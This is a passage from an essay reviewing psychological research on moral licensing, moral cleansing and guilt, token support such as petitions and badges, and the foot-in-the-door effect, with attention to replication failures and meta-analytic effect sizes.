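The negative number means that people who had seen a woman as the star applicant were less inclined to favour a man for the cement job than people who had seen a man. Excluding participants who favoured a woman, those who had seen a female star applicant averaged 4.7 on the seven-point scale, against 5.1 in the control group. This result shows consistency rather than licensing, and the effect is larger than most of the licensing effects in this section.

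The control groups leaned further towards men and White officers than Monin and Miller's control group had. This is evidence against the explanation that Americans have become less prejudiced since 2001, or more careful about what they say, and so had nothing left to license. When Xiao and colleagues asked at the end of the survey, participants said that picking the woman made a person less likely to be sexist. This suggests that choosing a star applicant still counts as a good deed, though participants may not have thought about it before being asked.

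A reviewer of the paper suggested a more interesting explanation, though the study has no data to test it. In 2001, students may have felt they were choosing the best applicant despite her sex. Later participants, after years of argument over affirmative action, may have worried that they seemed to be choosing her because she was a woman, so they then made a point of saying that sex shouldn't matter. If the reviewer is right, the same gesture can license people in one decade and restrain them in another, and researchers can't assume they know what an act means to the person doing it.

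Other attempts have also failed to find moral licensing. Rotella and Barclay asked people to recall a good deed, a bad deed or something neutral, and those who recalled a good deed gave the most to charity. Giurge and colleagues tested whether endorsing a female Democrat would make Democrats more willing to favour men for a stereotypically male job, much as endorsing Obama had seemed to make people more willing to favour White officers. They found no sign that it did.

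### Testing a random sample of the literature

Donnelly's project selected papers at random because people who repeat famous experiments may pick the ones they already distrust. Her team searched 224 articles for experiments that tested licensing and could be run online, and found about 110 in 53 papers. Twenty-two doctoral students each repeated one experiment from a randomly drawn paper. They preregistered their methods and analyses, asked the original researchers for materials, and used samples two and a half times as large as the originals. A second student checked each replication.

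Donnelly presented the results in 2024. They cover 25 findings because some experiments were expected to show licensing under one condition but not under another, and the team counted the two separately.

| | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| Neither | 24% | 72% |

The 8% consists of two findings, one of which was only marginally significant. In the clearer one, people who had earned money through a platform with a social purpose reported less of their taxable income.

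Moral licensing could still exist despite the 72%, because a replication with two and a half times the original sample can still be too small to detect a weak effect. If an original experiment had 84 people, the median in Ferguson and colleagues' collection, its replication had 210 and would detect a true effect of 0.15 only about one time in five.

But a small licensing effect that holds everywhere fits these results poorly too. If every replication had that one-in-five chance, about five of the 25 should have found licensing and practically none should have found consistency. Instead, at most two found licensing and five found consistency. If there were no effect in either direction, about one of the 25 would have been significant by chance, so five consistency results are more than chance would predict. The most natural reading is that good deeds lead to licensing in some situations and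 consistency in others, and that researchers don't yet know which situations lead to which.

The kind of behavior studied may help explain which results showed licensing and which showed consistency. Both licensing results involved a bad second act, dishonest reporting in one and a set of immoral actions in the other. All five consistency results involved the environment or charitable giving. Ferguson and colleagues found the same split between doing wrong and doing less good, but seven results are too few to prove anything.

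The original studies also appear underpowered. Their median power was 59% to detect the effects they reported and 11% to detect the effects the replications found.

### Does licensing need an audience?

The most promising defence of licensing is that all these failures share a cause, the lack of an audience. Rotella and colleagues argue that people license themselves mainly when somebody is watching. On this view, a good deed earns a reputation, and keeping a reputation takes less effort than building one, so people can ease off a little without looking bad. Early experiments took place in laboratories with other people around, but many later ones took place online, where participants had nobody to impress. If the audience matters, moving online would have removed the effect.

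To test this, Rotella and colleagues collected 155 comparisons and had two coders rate how visible participants' choices were when the studies gave enough detail. They corrected for publication bias by averaging 36 statistical models, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Some of the models assume that licensing exists, and others assume that it doesn't.

| Who could see participants' choices | Comparisons | People | Average before correction (g) | Average after correction (g) | Bayes factor for licensing |
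|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Others were present but not watching | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Somebody saw them directly | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 9.14 |

A Bayes factor of 0.11 means that the data are about nine times more likely if there is no licensing than if there is. (The article's running text gives 0.36, which would be much weaker evidence, but the abstract and the table both give 0.11.) So the evidence against licensing in private is about as strong as the evidence for it in front of an audience, where the effect is larger than is typical in social psychology.

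The difference between laboratory and online studies also supports this explanation. Before correction, the average effect was 0.30 in person and 0.09 online. Xiao's replication, Donnelly's project and the largest of Blanken's three experiments were all online, so if the explanation is right, none of them was a fair test of licensing.

If Rotella and colleagues are right, easy gestures are a worry only when the same people see both the gesture and the later choice. An anonymous donation would not license anybody, but signing a petition in front of friends might, as long as those friends are there when the organisers ask for volunteers.

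However, the evidence for the audience effect is thin. The eleven comparisons included 546 people in total, or about 25 per group. An experiment of that size reaches statistical significance only if the observed effect is about 0.57 or more. A few small studies that journals had selected for significance would therefore look much like these eleven even if the true effect were close to zero. The correction is meant to account for that selection, but it is imprecise with only eleven studies, and the 95% interval around the corrected estimate runs from 0.00 to 0.79. When Rotella and colleagues reran the analysis under six other sets of starting assumptions, the estimates fell to between 0.22 and 0.47, and in one of the six the evidence slightly favored no effect.

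A second problem is that nobody assigned participants at random to be watched or not. The coders sorted finished experiments, and those in which somebody watches may differ from the rest in many other ways, such as the kind of good deed, the kind of second act or the care that went into the study. Rotella and colleagues reply that observation made more difference than any other feature they coded, so no confounding feature could explain its effect. This doesn't rule out confounding, because a feature they didn't code could matter more, and by their own account they did not code study quality.

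Differences in audience also don't explain some of the most relevant failed replications. Blanken's first two replications took place in a laboratory, on paper, with an experimenter who showed each student to a desk or cubicle. The only known differences from the original experiments were the country and, in one of them, clearer instructions. The Dutch students had roughly the same audience as the original participants, but the effect still didn't appear. Those two experiments were too small to rule out a modest effect, but they can't have failed because of a move online.

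Monin and Miller's first survey, which started the field, was anonymous and still produced a large effect among men. If licensing requires an audience, that result was probably a fluke or greatly exaggerated. Defending the general idea this way therefore means giving up much of the early evidence.

Xiao and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the idea that licensing works through reputation. Without an audience there should have been no effect, but the cement question showed a clear effect in the wrong direction. They also measured how much each participant cared about reputation in general. Credentials should have made the most difference to people who cared about it, but there was no sign that they did. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a person who cares about her reputation may still feel unobserved when alone with a survey.

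Finally, Ferguson and colleagues compared experiments in which the same audience was present for both acts with those in which the second act seemed to belong to a separate study or a different researcher. A good reputation with one person shouldn't help with a stranger, so licensing should be stronger with a single audience. The average was 0.04 with the same audience and −0.09 with a different one, a difference in the predicted direction but well within the margin of error.

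The audience effect is a reasonable hypothesis. It was only partly derived from the data it is meant to explain, because Rotella and colleagues registered the prediction beforehand, and this counts in its favour. But the Bayes factor of 9.14 compares licensing with no effect and assumes that the eleven studies are otherwise sound. Something else about those studies may have produced the result, and a reader who takes that possibility seriously should change their odds by less than a factor of nine.

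### An experiment that would decide it

Rotella and colleagues recommend keeping the same observer for both acts, using a neutral control group, and checking whether participants knew they were being watched. An experiment that followed these recommendations and also randomly assigned people to an audience could settle the question. The existing evidence lacks that random assignment.

Suppose that several laboratories run an experiment as a registered report. An assistant asks half the participants to sign a petition for a local charity and the other half to fill in a form about their journey to the laboratory. Later the assistant explains that the charity needs help and asks each participant how many minutes of unpaid work, if any, they will do before leaving. Those who agree to help then have to do the work, so the second act takes real time and effort.

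Within each half, the researchers also randomly assign participants to answer publicly or privately. Some give both answers aloud to the assistant. The others write both answers down, seal them in envelopes and post them into a box that the assistant can't open until everybody has left. The assistant is in the room in both conditions, so they differ only in whether she learns what the participant chose. At the end, the researchers ask participants whether they thought she knew their choices.

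The test is whether signing, compared with the journey form, lowers the number of minutes people offer by more when they answer aloud to the assistant than when they answer in private. A higher offer aloud is not enough, because people will probably offer more minutes aloud whether or not they signed. Asking for minutes instead of a yes or no helps because, if nearly everyone says yes to the assistant's face, yes-or-no answers could hardly differ between those who signed and those who didn't.

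The sample size needed depends on the size of the effect. If licensing is 0.51 in front of an audience and zero in private, about 160 people in each of the four groups, or 650 in total, would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If the effect in front of an audience is only 0.22, the lowest estimate from Rotella and colleagues' alternative analyses, the study would need about 3,500 people. Several laboratories would have to share the work of bringing in that many participants one at a time.

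If signing reduced the offers people made aloud but not their sealed offers, Rotella and colleagues would be right, and the failed online replications would be weak evidence about public gestures. If it reduced both, self-image would again be a plausible explanation, and the failed replications would need a new one. If it reduced neither in a sample of 3,500, any effect of this gesture on this kind of help would have to be very small, with or without an audience. The researchers should then run the same design with a chance to cheat as the second act, since most of the licensing found in the pooled studies involved cheating.

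## Moral cleansing, confession and expressed guilt

Moral licensing begins with a good deed, whereas people who voice regret about their own work usually think they have done something wrong or helped to do it. Research on guilt fits them better. Guilty people seem to help more, but a gesture may relieve their guilt before it has led to anything useful.

### Three kinds of moral cleansing

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues used the term "moral cleansing" in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), a set of experiments on thoughts that people consider forbidden. Some participants read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a large sum on saving one dying boy or on the hospital's other needs. The idea of putting a price on a child's life made participants angry and more willing to volunteer for a campaign to promote organ donation. They had done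 nothing wrong themselves, but Tetlock and his colleagues thought that merely contemplating such a trade made people feel tainted, and that a good deed reassured them about their own values. In another experiment, people committed to racial equality learned that they had unknowingly relied on race-linked statistics, and then tried to show that they were fair-minded.

West and Zhong (2015) later divided moral cleansing into three kinds. If a factory manager has let chemicals leak into a river, cleaning up the river would be restitution. Giving money to a school would be behavioural cleansing, because he would be making up for one failing by doing good somewhere else. Washing or performing a ritual would be symbolic cleansing.

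All three may make him feel better, but only restitution helps the river. Confession can be either symbolic cleansing or a costly act, depending on who hears it and what they can do about it. Telling a priest about the leak leaves the river as it was, while telling the environmental regulator may be the quickest way to get it cleaned up, though he may lose his job.

### Does guilt make people do more?

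Most experiments on guilt give people something to feel guilty about and then ask them for help. Ferguson and colleagues describe one by Carlsmith and Gross in which participants who believed they had given another person painful electric shocks were more likely than others to volunteer for an environmental campaign.

Alongside their analysis of good first acts, Ferguson and colleagues ran a second one on bad first acts, with 132 comparisons and 14,443 people. A positive number here means that people behaved better after a bad act than after a neutral one:

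| Second act | Comparisons | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 132 | 0.23 | 0.15 to 0.32 |
| Something good, such as donating or volunteering | 113 | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| Something bad, such as cheating | 18 | −0.02 | −0.28 to 0.24 |

People who had done wrong, or had recalled or imagined doing so, gave and volunteered more. There was no sign that they cheated less, though 18 comparisons are too few to say much about that.

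Ferguson and colleagues conclude that publication bias has inflated the average effect of 0.27. Their funnel plots looked fairly symmetrical, but two statistical corrections reduced the average to −0.01 and 0.12, and both intervals include zero. They don't take either corrected figure as the true effect, because both methods can overcorrect when studies are varied and small, as these were (the median comparison had 72 people). Only five of the 132 comparisons came from unpublished work, and more recent studies tended to find smaller effects.

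The average was 0.30 when people only said what they would do and 0.16 when they had to do something. This difference is within the margin of error, but a sceptic would expect its direction, since saying that one would help takes no effort.

It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to guilt. If guilt were the cause, people should do more to make up for harming somebody than for failing to help. The average effects were practically the same, at 0.25 and 0.27. In some of the studies of failing to help, a researcher made an unreasonably large request, waited for a refusal and then asked for something smaller. People may agree to the smaller request because the researcher has backed down, or because it seems small by comparison, without feeling guilty.

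If guilt does increase helping, that suggests an engineer who feels guilty about her work will do more to put things right than one who doesn't. It would be evidence against symbolic gestures only if saying she felt guilty also made her feel less guilty.

Stated this way, the worry also has a limit, because a gesture that works only by relieving guilt can't reduce helping by more than the guilt had increased it. The engineer would go back to doing what she would have done with a clear conscience. If guilt raises helping by 0.27 on average, an average gesture could lower it by at most 0.27, and by less if the true figure is nearer 0.12.

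### Washing after recalling a wrong

In 2006, Chen-Bo Zhong and Katie Liljenquist published the best-known experiment on whether an easy act relieves guilt. *A replication failure*, a set of course notes from PSU Psychology, reprints much of their method and results. They ran four experiments, the first three of which tested whether thinking about wrongdoing makes people want to be clean. In one of these, 67% of students who had recalled an unethical deed chose an antiseptic wipe over a pencil as a free gift, compared with 33% of those who had recalled an ethical one.

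The fourth experiment tested how washing affects a guilty person's willingness to help. Forty-five students typed a description of something unethical they had done. The researchers then gave some of them (22, according to Scientific American's *Washing Hands Reduces Moral Taint*) an antiseptic wipe, saying that a research board recommended it after using public computers. All the students rated their emotions and then heard about a graduate student who desperately needed volunteers for her dissertation research but couldn't pay them. Of those who had not washed, 74% offered to help, compared with 41% of those who had.

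These percentages represent 17 of 23 students and 9 of 22. The gap is 33 percentage points, but with so few people, the data are compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about 6 to 60 points. If one more of the students who washed had offered to help, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual threshold.

The experiment also had no neutral baseline, such as a group of students who recalled an ordinary day. If about 41% of that group would have volunteered, recalling a wrong made people more helpful and using the wipe cancelled the increase. If 74% would have volunteered, recalling a wrong made no difference, and something about the wipe made people less willing to help, perhaps irritation at an extra hygiene rule.

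The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. The difference between 74% and 41% is a standardised effect size of about 0.8. In the studies that Ferguson and colleagues pooled, recalling a bad deed raised good behaviour by only 0.20 on average. If the wipe worked only by removing guilt, it reduced helpfulness by roughly four times as much as recalled guilt normally increases it. These students may have felt unusually guilty, but a small experiment more likely produced an exaggerated result.

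Zhong and Liljenquist acknowledged that "there are surely limits to the absolution afforded by a bar of soap" (quoted in National Geographic's *The Lady Macbeth effect*).

### What happened when others tried it

FORRT's *Washing Away Your Sins*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists five attempts to repeat the 2006 work. Four failed, but two of those were not about volunteering. Earp, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *Out, Damned Spot*, repeated an experiment in which people copied out a story about either helping or sabotaging a colleague and then rated household products. The original had 27 participants. Earp's team tested 153 British students, 156 Americans and 286 Indians, and the sabotage story did not make cleaning products more attractive in any of the three samples. Among the British students, the average ratings after the two stories were 3.09 and 3.08 on a seven-point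 scale. Many Labs 2, a large international project, also used the copying task and found no effect.

Three teams retried the volunteering experiment. Fayard and colleagues in 2009 and Gámez and colleagues in Spain in 2011 found no effect. Earp and colleagues consider neither result conclusive, because both teams added personality questionnaires and altered the procedure, and the Spanish samples were quite small. In 2013, Reuven and colleagues found that cleaning reduced people's willingness to help. However, their study was about obsessive-compulsive disorder, and the effect seemed stronger in people with the disorder, for whom washing may mean something different than it does for most people.

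A later experiment measured help that took more effort than saying yes. Participants wrote about a past wrong and then washed their hands, watched a video of someone washing or watched a video of someone typing. Afterwards they could help a doctoral student by taking questionnaires home and returning them within three weeks. Guilt and helping were both lowest among those who had washed and highest among those who had watched the typing. This is closer to what critics of gestures have in mind, because the help came later and outside the laboratory. But again everyone had recalled a wrong, so the experiment can't show how people with a clear conscience would have behaved.

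The meta-analyses don't settle the matter either. Siev, Zuckerman and Siev (2018), in *The Relationship Between Immorality And Cleansing*, pooled 15 studies of whether thoughts of wrongdoing make people want to wash. The average effect was 0.17, but among studies from independent laboratories it was 0.07, indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence on whether a gesture relieves guilt, because someone might never think of washing and still feel relieved after doing it. According to the British Psychological Society, Siev's team think the evidence for such relief is stronger, with several successful independent replications.

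*Wipe it off*, a much larger meta-analysis, covers 230 experiments and 42,793 people. It found an average effect of 0.315, and eight ways of correcting for publication bias gave estimates between 0.103 and 0.331, so washing probably does have some effect. But the average combines the causes of washing with its consequences, and moral topics with others, so it doesn't show how much washing reduces later help. A person who feels less guilty after washing may still help for other reasons.

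Washing is also a strange stand-in for the gestures that people argue about, because it communicates nothing to others and has no connection with the wrong. Someone who admits a wrong in public has to think about it and hear how others respond, which could prolong the guilt.

### Confession before a donation

Experimenters have studied confession less than hand-washing. Harris, Benson and Hall, in *The Effects of Confession on Altruism* (1975), asked Catholics for a donation either on their way into confession or on their way out. Those asked on the way in gave more, which is consistent with guilt making people generous and confession relieving that guilt.

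But the researchers did not randomly assign anybody to confess. People leaving confession may be in a hurry to get home or still have prayers to say as penance, while people arriving may be nervous and eager to look good, including to themselves. Tossing a coin to decide whether to approach each person before or after confession would make the two groups similar, but one group would still be on its way home. A better experiment would assign people to confess either now or in an hour, and ask everyone for money at the same moment in between.

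Besides admitting a sin, a Catholic penitent is supposed to be sorry for it, to intend not to repeat it and to do the penance the priest sets. If people give less after confession, it may be because they feel the penance has settled what they owe. That explanation would not apply to someone who admits a wrong at work and receives no penance.

Confessing doesn't always bring relief. Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi, in *I Cheated, but Only a Little* (2014), studied people who had a chance to cheat for money and then a chance to confess. Many of those who confessed admitted only part of what they had done, and these partial confessors felt worse than people who confessed everything or nothing. The study didn't measure whether they went on to help anyone, but it is some evidence against the idea that a partial confession is an easy way to clear one's conscience. If it leaves people feeling worse, their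 guilt can still motivate them.

### "The physicists have known sin"

People can confess to claim credit as well as to relieve guilt. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, said in a lecture at MIT in November 1947 that "the physicists have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose." The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped to design the atomic bomb, is supposed to have replied that people sometimes confess a sin in order to take credit for it. His reply is known only second-hand and in more than one wording, so the gist is more reliable than the exact words.

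Von Neumann had a point, since nobody can be guilty of building the atomic bomb without having been important enough to build it. Just before his famous line, Oppenheimer said that physicists felt a peculiarly intimate responsibility for suggesting, supporting and largely achieving atomic weapons. A proud man could have used almost the same words. But what Oppenheimer said was true, and playing down his profession's part would have made a physicist more evasive without making him more modest.

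Wanting credit for a confession doesn't prove that the speaker will do nothing more, though people who distrust confessions often treat it as proof. A man who thinks he is important may rest on his reputation for having a conscience, or he may decide that his opposition would count for a lot and that he should voice it. One has to look at what he does next to find out which.

If the confession relieved Oppenheimer's guilt, we would expect him to have felt better and done less about nuclear weapons than he otherwise would have. His wording doesn't sound like relief, since he called sin a knowledge that physicists can't lose, but saying that one's guilt is permanent can itself be comforting.

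Observers seem to care a good deal about whether good deeds make a guilty person feel better. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* reports experiments in which participants judged a man who privately did good deeds at odds with his public work, such as supporting an anti-smoking cause. They thought he was more of a hypocrite, and praised him less, than if he had supported an anti-obesity cause. They assumed he was trying to clear his conscience, which looked hypocritical to them when it worked. They objected that he felt better than he deserved to. That is a separate question from whether he did less good as a result, and a charity still benefits from a hypocrite's donation.

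A confession can also commit the speaker to change if it says what will change. When Oppenheimer said "the physicists have known sin", he named no act, made no promise and spread the guilt over a whole profession. If he had said "I will not work on the hydrogen bomb", anyone could have checked whether he kept his word.

Some evidence suggests that vagueness matters. In an experiment by Cornelissen and colleagues, described by Ferguson and colleagues, people who recalled an unethical act while thinking about abstract moral values then gave less and cheated more, while those who thought about the concrete consequences of what they had done then behaved better. That would make Oppenheimer's lofty phrasing riskier than concrete phrasing. But when Ferguson and colleagues pooled the studies of bad first acts, it made little difference whether people focused on character or on actions, as was also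 true for good first acts.

After his confession, Oppenheimer continued his weapons work but also took a costly stand against the hydrogen bomb, which fits neither a simple story of relief nor one of repentance. When he gave the lecture, he chaired the committee that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission on weapons, and he stayed on. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. His opposition counted against him in the hearings that ended with the loss of his security clearance in 1954. The confession probably didn't cause his opposition, because the other members who attended the 1949 meeting gave the same advice.

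## Small acts of support and what follows them

People often wear a badge, sign a petition or buy recycled paper because they like the cause, without feeling guilty. Researchers call this token support, meaning a show of support that takes little effort or money, and they have made two opposed predictions about what it leads to.

One prediction is that token support satisfies people. Someone who signs a petition supporting her local library wants to feel that she is helping, or wants her neighbours to see her helping. Her signature achieves that, so she has less reason to give up a Saturday to canvass. Another prediction is that token support leads people to do more. After signing, she thinks of herself as one of the library's supporters, and it feels inconsistent to refuse when the organisers ring about canvassing.

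We can't tell from the figures of real campaigns which of these predictions is right. The blog post *Online Slacktivism* (2014) discusses a study by Lewis and colleagues of the Save Darfur cause on Facebook, which people could join with a click. Fewer than 1% of members donated through it, and members' activity fell quickly. Appeals by post typically bring donations from 2% to 8% of recipients. Clicking seems to have satisfied people's wish to help, but most of them might have done nothing for Darfur without Facebook.

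### Public and private gestures

The best-known experiments on token support appear in *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), by Kristofferson, White and Peloza. Critics use "slacktivism" to mean token support from people unwilling to do more. In one experiment, shortly before Remembrance Day, researchers on a Canadian campus handed out poppies, the emblem of remembrance for soldiers killed in war. Some people got a poppy to wear on their coats, others got one in an envelope, and a third group got nothing. Soon afterwards, everyone had a chance to donate to veterans, and the people with a poppy in an envelope gave the most. In further experiments, with gestures such as signing a petition or joining a Facebook group, people also helped more after a private gesture than after a public one.

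Kristofferson and his co-authors think a public gesture satisfies people's wish to look good, which leaves them less reason to help again. A private gesture doesn't impress anyone, so people who make one are more likely to think about their own values and act on them. In line with this, the difference between public and private gestures shrank when people thought about how their values matched the charity's.

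People who wore a poppy, a public gesture, gave about as much as people who had none, while the private gesture increased giving. The experiments therefore don't show that public gestures reduce help, although Ferguson and colleagues cite them as showing licensing after public gestures and consistency after private ones. A charity would gain nothing by giving up badges because of this study, but it might gain something by handing them out in envelopes.

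The result only partly fits the claim that licensing happens only when other people are watching. Being seen seems to have removed the benefit of the gesture, but it didn't make people less generous than they would otherwise have been.

Other experiments on token support have had mixed results. In work by Cornelissen, participants who could click a box marked "I support UNICEF" later thought up fewer slogans for UNICEF than participants who had no box, as the satisfaction account predicts. However, the box made no difference to whether people bought a chocolate bar from the charity, which was the act that cost money.

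Green gestures were once among the main examples of licensing. Several studies had suggested that people who do one thing for the environment are then less likely to do another. *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* (2021) reports that a preregistered replication of one of these studies found no evidence of this effect. In Donnelly's audit, the significant results on environmental behaviour pointed towards consistency rather than licensing.

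### The foot-in-the-door technique

The prediction that small acts lead to larger ones has much older support. Salespeople and fundraisers have long known that someone who agrees to a small request is more likely to agree to a bigger one later. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, after the salesman who uses his foot to stop a customer from closing the door.

Freedman and Fraser published the first experiments on whether a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one later in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). In one experiment, a researcher asked Californian householders to display a small sign about safe driving. About two weeks later, a different person asked them to put up a large, ugly sign on their front lawn saying "Drive Carefully". Of those who had received the small request, 76% agreed, compared with 17% of householders who had not been approached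 before. Nearly half of those whose first request had concerned an unrelated cause, such as keeping California beautiful, also agreed.

The usual explanation is self-perception: having put up one sign, the householder sees himself as the kind of person who does such things.

Ferguson and colleagues pooled 37 comparisons in which both requests were for help with something good, such as wearing a button for a charity. The average effect was −0.44, with an interval from −0.59 to −0.29, where a negative value means consistency. If 30 in 100 people would agree to canvass for the library without any earlier request, an effect of this size would raise that to about 49 in 100 among people whom the organisers had first asked to do something small. Across the interval, the figure would range from 42 to 56.

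This is the largest effect in Ferguson and colleagues' analysis of good first acts, and it goes against licensing. It also held up better than the licensing results when they tested for missing studies. One of their two correction methods found no sign that studies were missing. The other did, but its corrected estimate was −0.47, slightly further from zero than the uncorrected one. They still warn that the true effect may be smaller. The comparisons go back as far as 1972, and any null results from that time are probably lost. All the unpublished work they collected came from other kinds of study.

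The true effect also varies a good deal between studies, with a standard deviation that Ferguson and colleagues estimate at 0.35. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one in ten is in the direction of licensing, meaning that the small act reduces later support. So starting with a small request will usually help a fundraiser but will sometimes backfire.

### Gestures that nobody follows up

Outside the foot-in-the-door studies, good first acts had practically no effect on later good acts, so this result can't be assumed to hold for all easy gestures. Ferguson and colleagues couldn't explain the difference by any feature they had coded, but they suggest two that they couldn't test. Foot-in-the-door studies always ask for help and then for more help, whereas other experiments may follow an imagined good deed with, for example, a chance to donate. The second request in foot-in-the-door studies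 is also always larger than the first.

Both features depend on someone asking twice, and the −0.44 measures how people respond to a request. If nobody calls the people who signed the petition, they have no second request to agree to, however much they have come to see themselves as supporters. To help with the canvassing, they would have to find out when it is and turn up uninvited. An experiment that measures responses to a direct request can't show how many of them would.

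People may also agree to a second request partly because of who is asking. It is awkward to refuse a researcher a few minutes after agreeing to help her, and more awkward if the second request is obviously related to the first. Someone who clicks "like" at home has no researcher to disappoint. Awkwardness can't be the whole explanation, because Freedman and Fraser's second caller was a stranger and the effect was still large. But the pooled analysis would have excluded their experiment, because it covers only second acts in the same session as the first.

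Many of these second acts were also promises. Ferguson and colleagues counted signing up to volunteer as real behaviour, as long as participants believed the request was genuine. That rule is reasonable, but many of the people who sign up to volunteer for a charity may not turn up.

Another difference is who makes the first gesture. Foot-in-the-door researchers choose a first request so small that nearly everybody agrees to it, but most people ignore ordinary petitions, and the few who sign are unusual. Suppose organisers ask 100 people to sign a petition, 80 of them sign, and signing changes nobody's behaviour. If 35 of the 100 are willing to canvass anyway, and all 35 are among the signers, 44% of signers will canvass. The organisers may compare this with 35% among people they never approached and wrongly conclude that signing made people more willing to canvass.

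In *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?* (2013), Lee and Hsieh offered people an online petition about gun control. Those who signed were more likely to donate to a related charity, but they had chosen whether to sign, so signing may not have caused the difference.

A petition that collects phone numbers gives an organiser a reason to ring people who have already said yes once, and the evidence suggests that more of them will say yes again. If it doesn't collect numbers, it may do no harm, but she shouldn't expect it to produce canvassers.

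The worst that follows a symbolic gesture is probably indifference. If someone puts a sticker on her laptop and nobody asks her for anything else, she will most likely do nothing more, but her inaction doesn't show that the sticker satisfied her.

### Does the first act have to cost something?

A sticker costs almost nothing, and some researchers think the cost of a gesture determines whether it leads people to do more. *Paying to Be Nice* (Gneezy, Imas and colleagues, 2012) proposed that a good deed leads to more good behaviour when the person pays for it. In this account, which also relies on self-perception, people see a costly good deed as a sign of who they are. They learn little about themselves from one that costs nothing, so they have less reason to live up to it.

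In a laboratory experiment, Gneezy and her co-authors randomly assigned some participants to make a donation at their own expense and others to make one that cost them nothing. Those who had paid were more likely to be honest afterwards. The costless donation did not lead to consistency, and the researchers think such acts can even produce licensing. They say their large field experiment supports the same account.

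A weakness of this design, as *Altruism begets altruism* points out, is that neither group chose to donate. A donation that researchers impose on a participant is no evidence that she is generous, so it is hard to see why she would infer anything about herself from it. The forced donation may instead have put the idea of generosity in her mind. Random assignment was the right way to separate the effect of paying from the character of people who choose to pay, but it also removed the choice that the theory depends on. *Altruism begets altruism* instead nudges people towards giving but leaves the decision to them. People who gave more because of the nudge then gave more later.

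No one seems to have published a direct replication of the experiment by Gneezy and colleagues. Donnelly lists cost among the conditions that may determine whether licensing or consistency occurs, and says the whole matter is not well understood.

The pooled evidence doesn't help the theory much. Ferguson and colleagues had no direct measure of cost, so they used the type of first act as a rough substitute, on the assumption that doing something takes more effort than imagining it. At first sight, the results fit:

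| First act | Comparisons | Average effect (g; minus means consistency) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined, or otherwise hypothetical | 93 | 0.17 |
| Recalled | 45 | About 0 |
| Actually performed | 75 | −0.16 |

But all the foot-in-the-door studies use performed acts, which shifts the bottom row towards consistency. After Ferguson and colleagues adjusted for this and other overlaps, the difference between performed and hypothetical acts was 0.13 in the predicted direction, with a margin of error that included zero. Cost could still have a modest effect, especially since their categories group clicking a box with an hour of unpaid work.

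The cost theory also conflicts somewhat with the foot-in-the-door technique. If acts that require little effort reveal nothing about a person, a small first request should not make people more helpful, yet it does. Perhaps even a small favour requires enough of a person to count, since wearing a button takes a little trouble and some willingness to be seen. An earlier meta-analysis by Burger supports this, because it found stronger effects after larger first requests. In addition, participants who made the "costless" donation in the laboratory gave up nothing, which is less than any real gesture requires.

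If the theory is right, the gestures that critics despise most are the least likely to lead to further support. But a person who does something demanding won't necessarily do more, since she may already have done all she can.

### When a weak measure displaces a strong one

The cases so far involve a gesture and a costly action by the same person. In politics and in companies, people often choose between a mild measure and a strong one, and they may reject the strong one because the mild one is available.

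*Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in making policy, in which introducing a green default lowered support for a carbon tax. A green default enrolls households in renewable electricity unless they opt out. It is popular because nobody has to give anything up, but it reduces emissions much less than a carbon tax would.

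Hagmann and his co-authors think the default gave people false hope that climate change could be dealt with cheaply. They tested this by telling participants how little the default would achieve and by making the tax seem less expensive. The default then no longer lowered support for the tax, and the default itself remained as popular as before.

This is displacement of a costly measure by a cheap one, which is what critics of gestures fear, but it needn't involve licensing. A participant who is licensing herself thinks "I have done my share". A participant with false hope thinks "somebody is already dealing with it". The first is a thought about herself and the second is a thought about the climate. They lead to different behaviour in several ways:

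| | "I have done my share" | "Somebody is already dealing with it" |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it affect? | Mainly people who made the gesture | Anyone who hears about the measure |
| Does news that the measure has failed remove it? | Not necessarily, since she still did her bit | Yes |
| Could it lead to bad behaviour elsewhere? | Yes, if she is spending moral credits | No |

Suppose that a petition against closing a library gets 20,000 signatures, and a newspaper reports that the council is wavering. Turnout for canvassing then falls. If it falls equally among people who signed and people who didn't, the likely reason is that everybody thinks the library is safe, and the organisers can fix the problem by announcing that the council still means to close it. If turnout falls only among those who signed, and the announcement doesn't bring them back, moral licensing is the better explanation.

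The carbon tax experiments fit the second column better, since correct information removed the effect, but they don't quite rule out the first. A person who learns that the default hardly reduces emissions may also conclude that she earned very little credit by supporting it. In a cleaner test, researchers would tell half the participants that another government department had already introduced the default, so they could take no credit for it, and let the other half introduce it themselves. False hope should lower support for the tax in both groups, while licensing should lower it mainly in the second.

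Accusing people of complacency is useless if they simply have the wrong facts. They may also have good reason to do less. When a hospital appoints an infection-control nurse, the doctors may spend less time checking whether others have washed their hands. That is a sensible division of labour if she is good at her job. It becomes dangerous only if she has no authority, or if the hospital appointed her just for show.

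These experiments measured stated support, and it is easier to drop support for a tax in a survey than to vote against one. But a government needs support to pass a tax, so the result is closer to the real decision than a pledge of a few dollars is to real generosity.

### Employers' good works and workers' conduct

A company's good deeds might also affect how its staff behave. John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested this in a field experiment, reported in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021). They hired more than 1,500 people online for a short job copying text from scanned images. Workers could cheat, for example by taking pay in advance and not doing the work, or by claiming a readable image was illegible. Some workers learned that their employer would also give money to charity.

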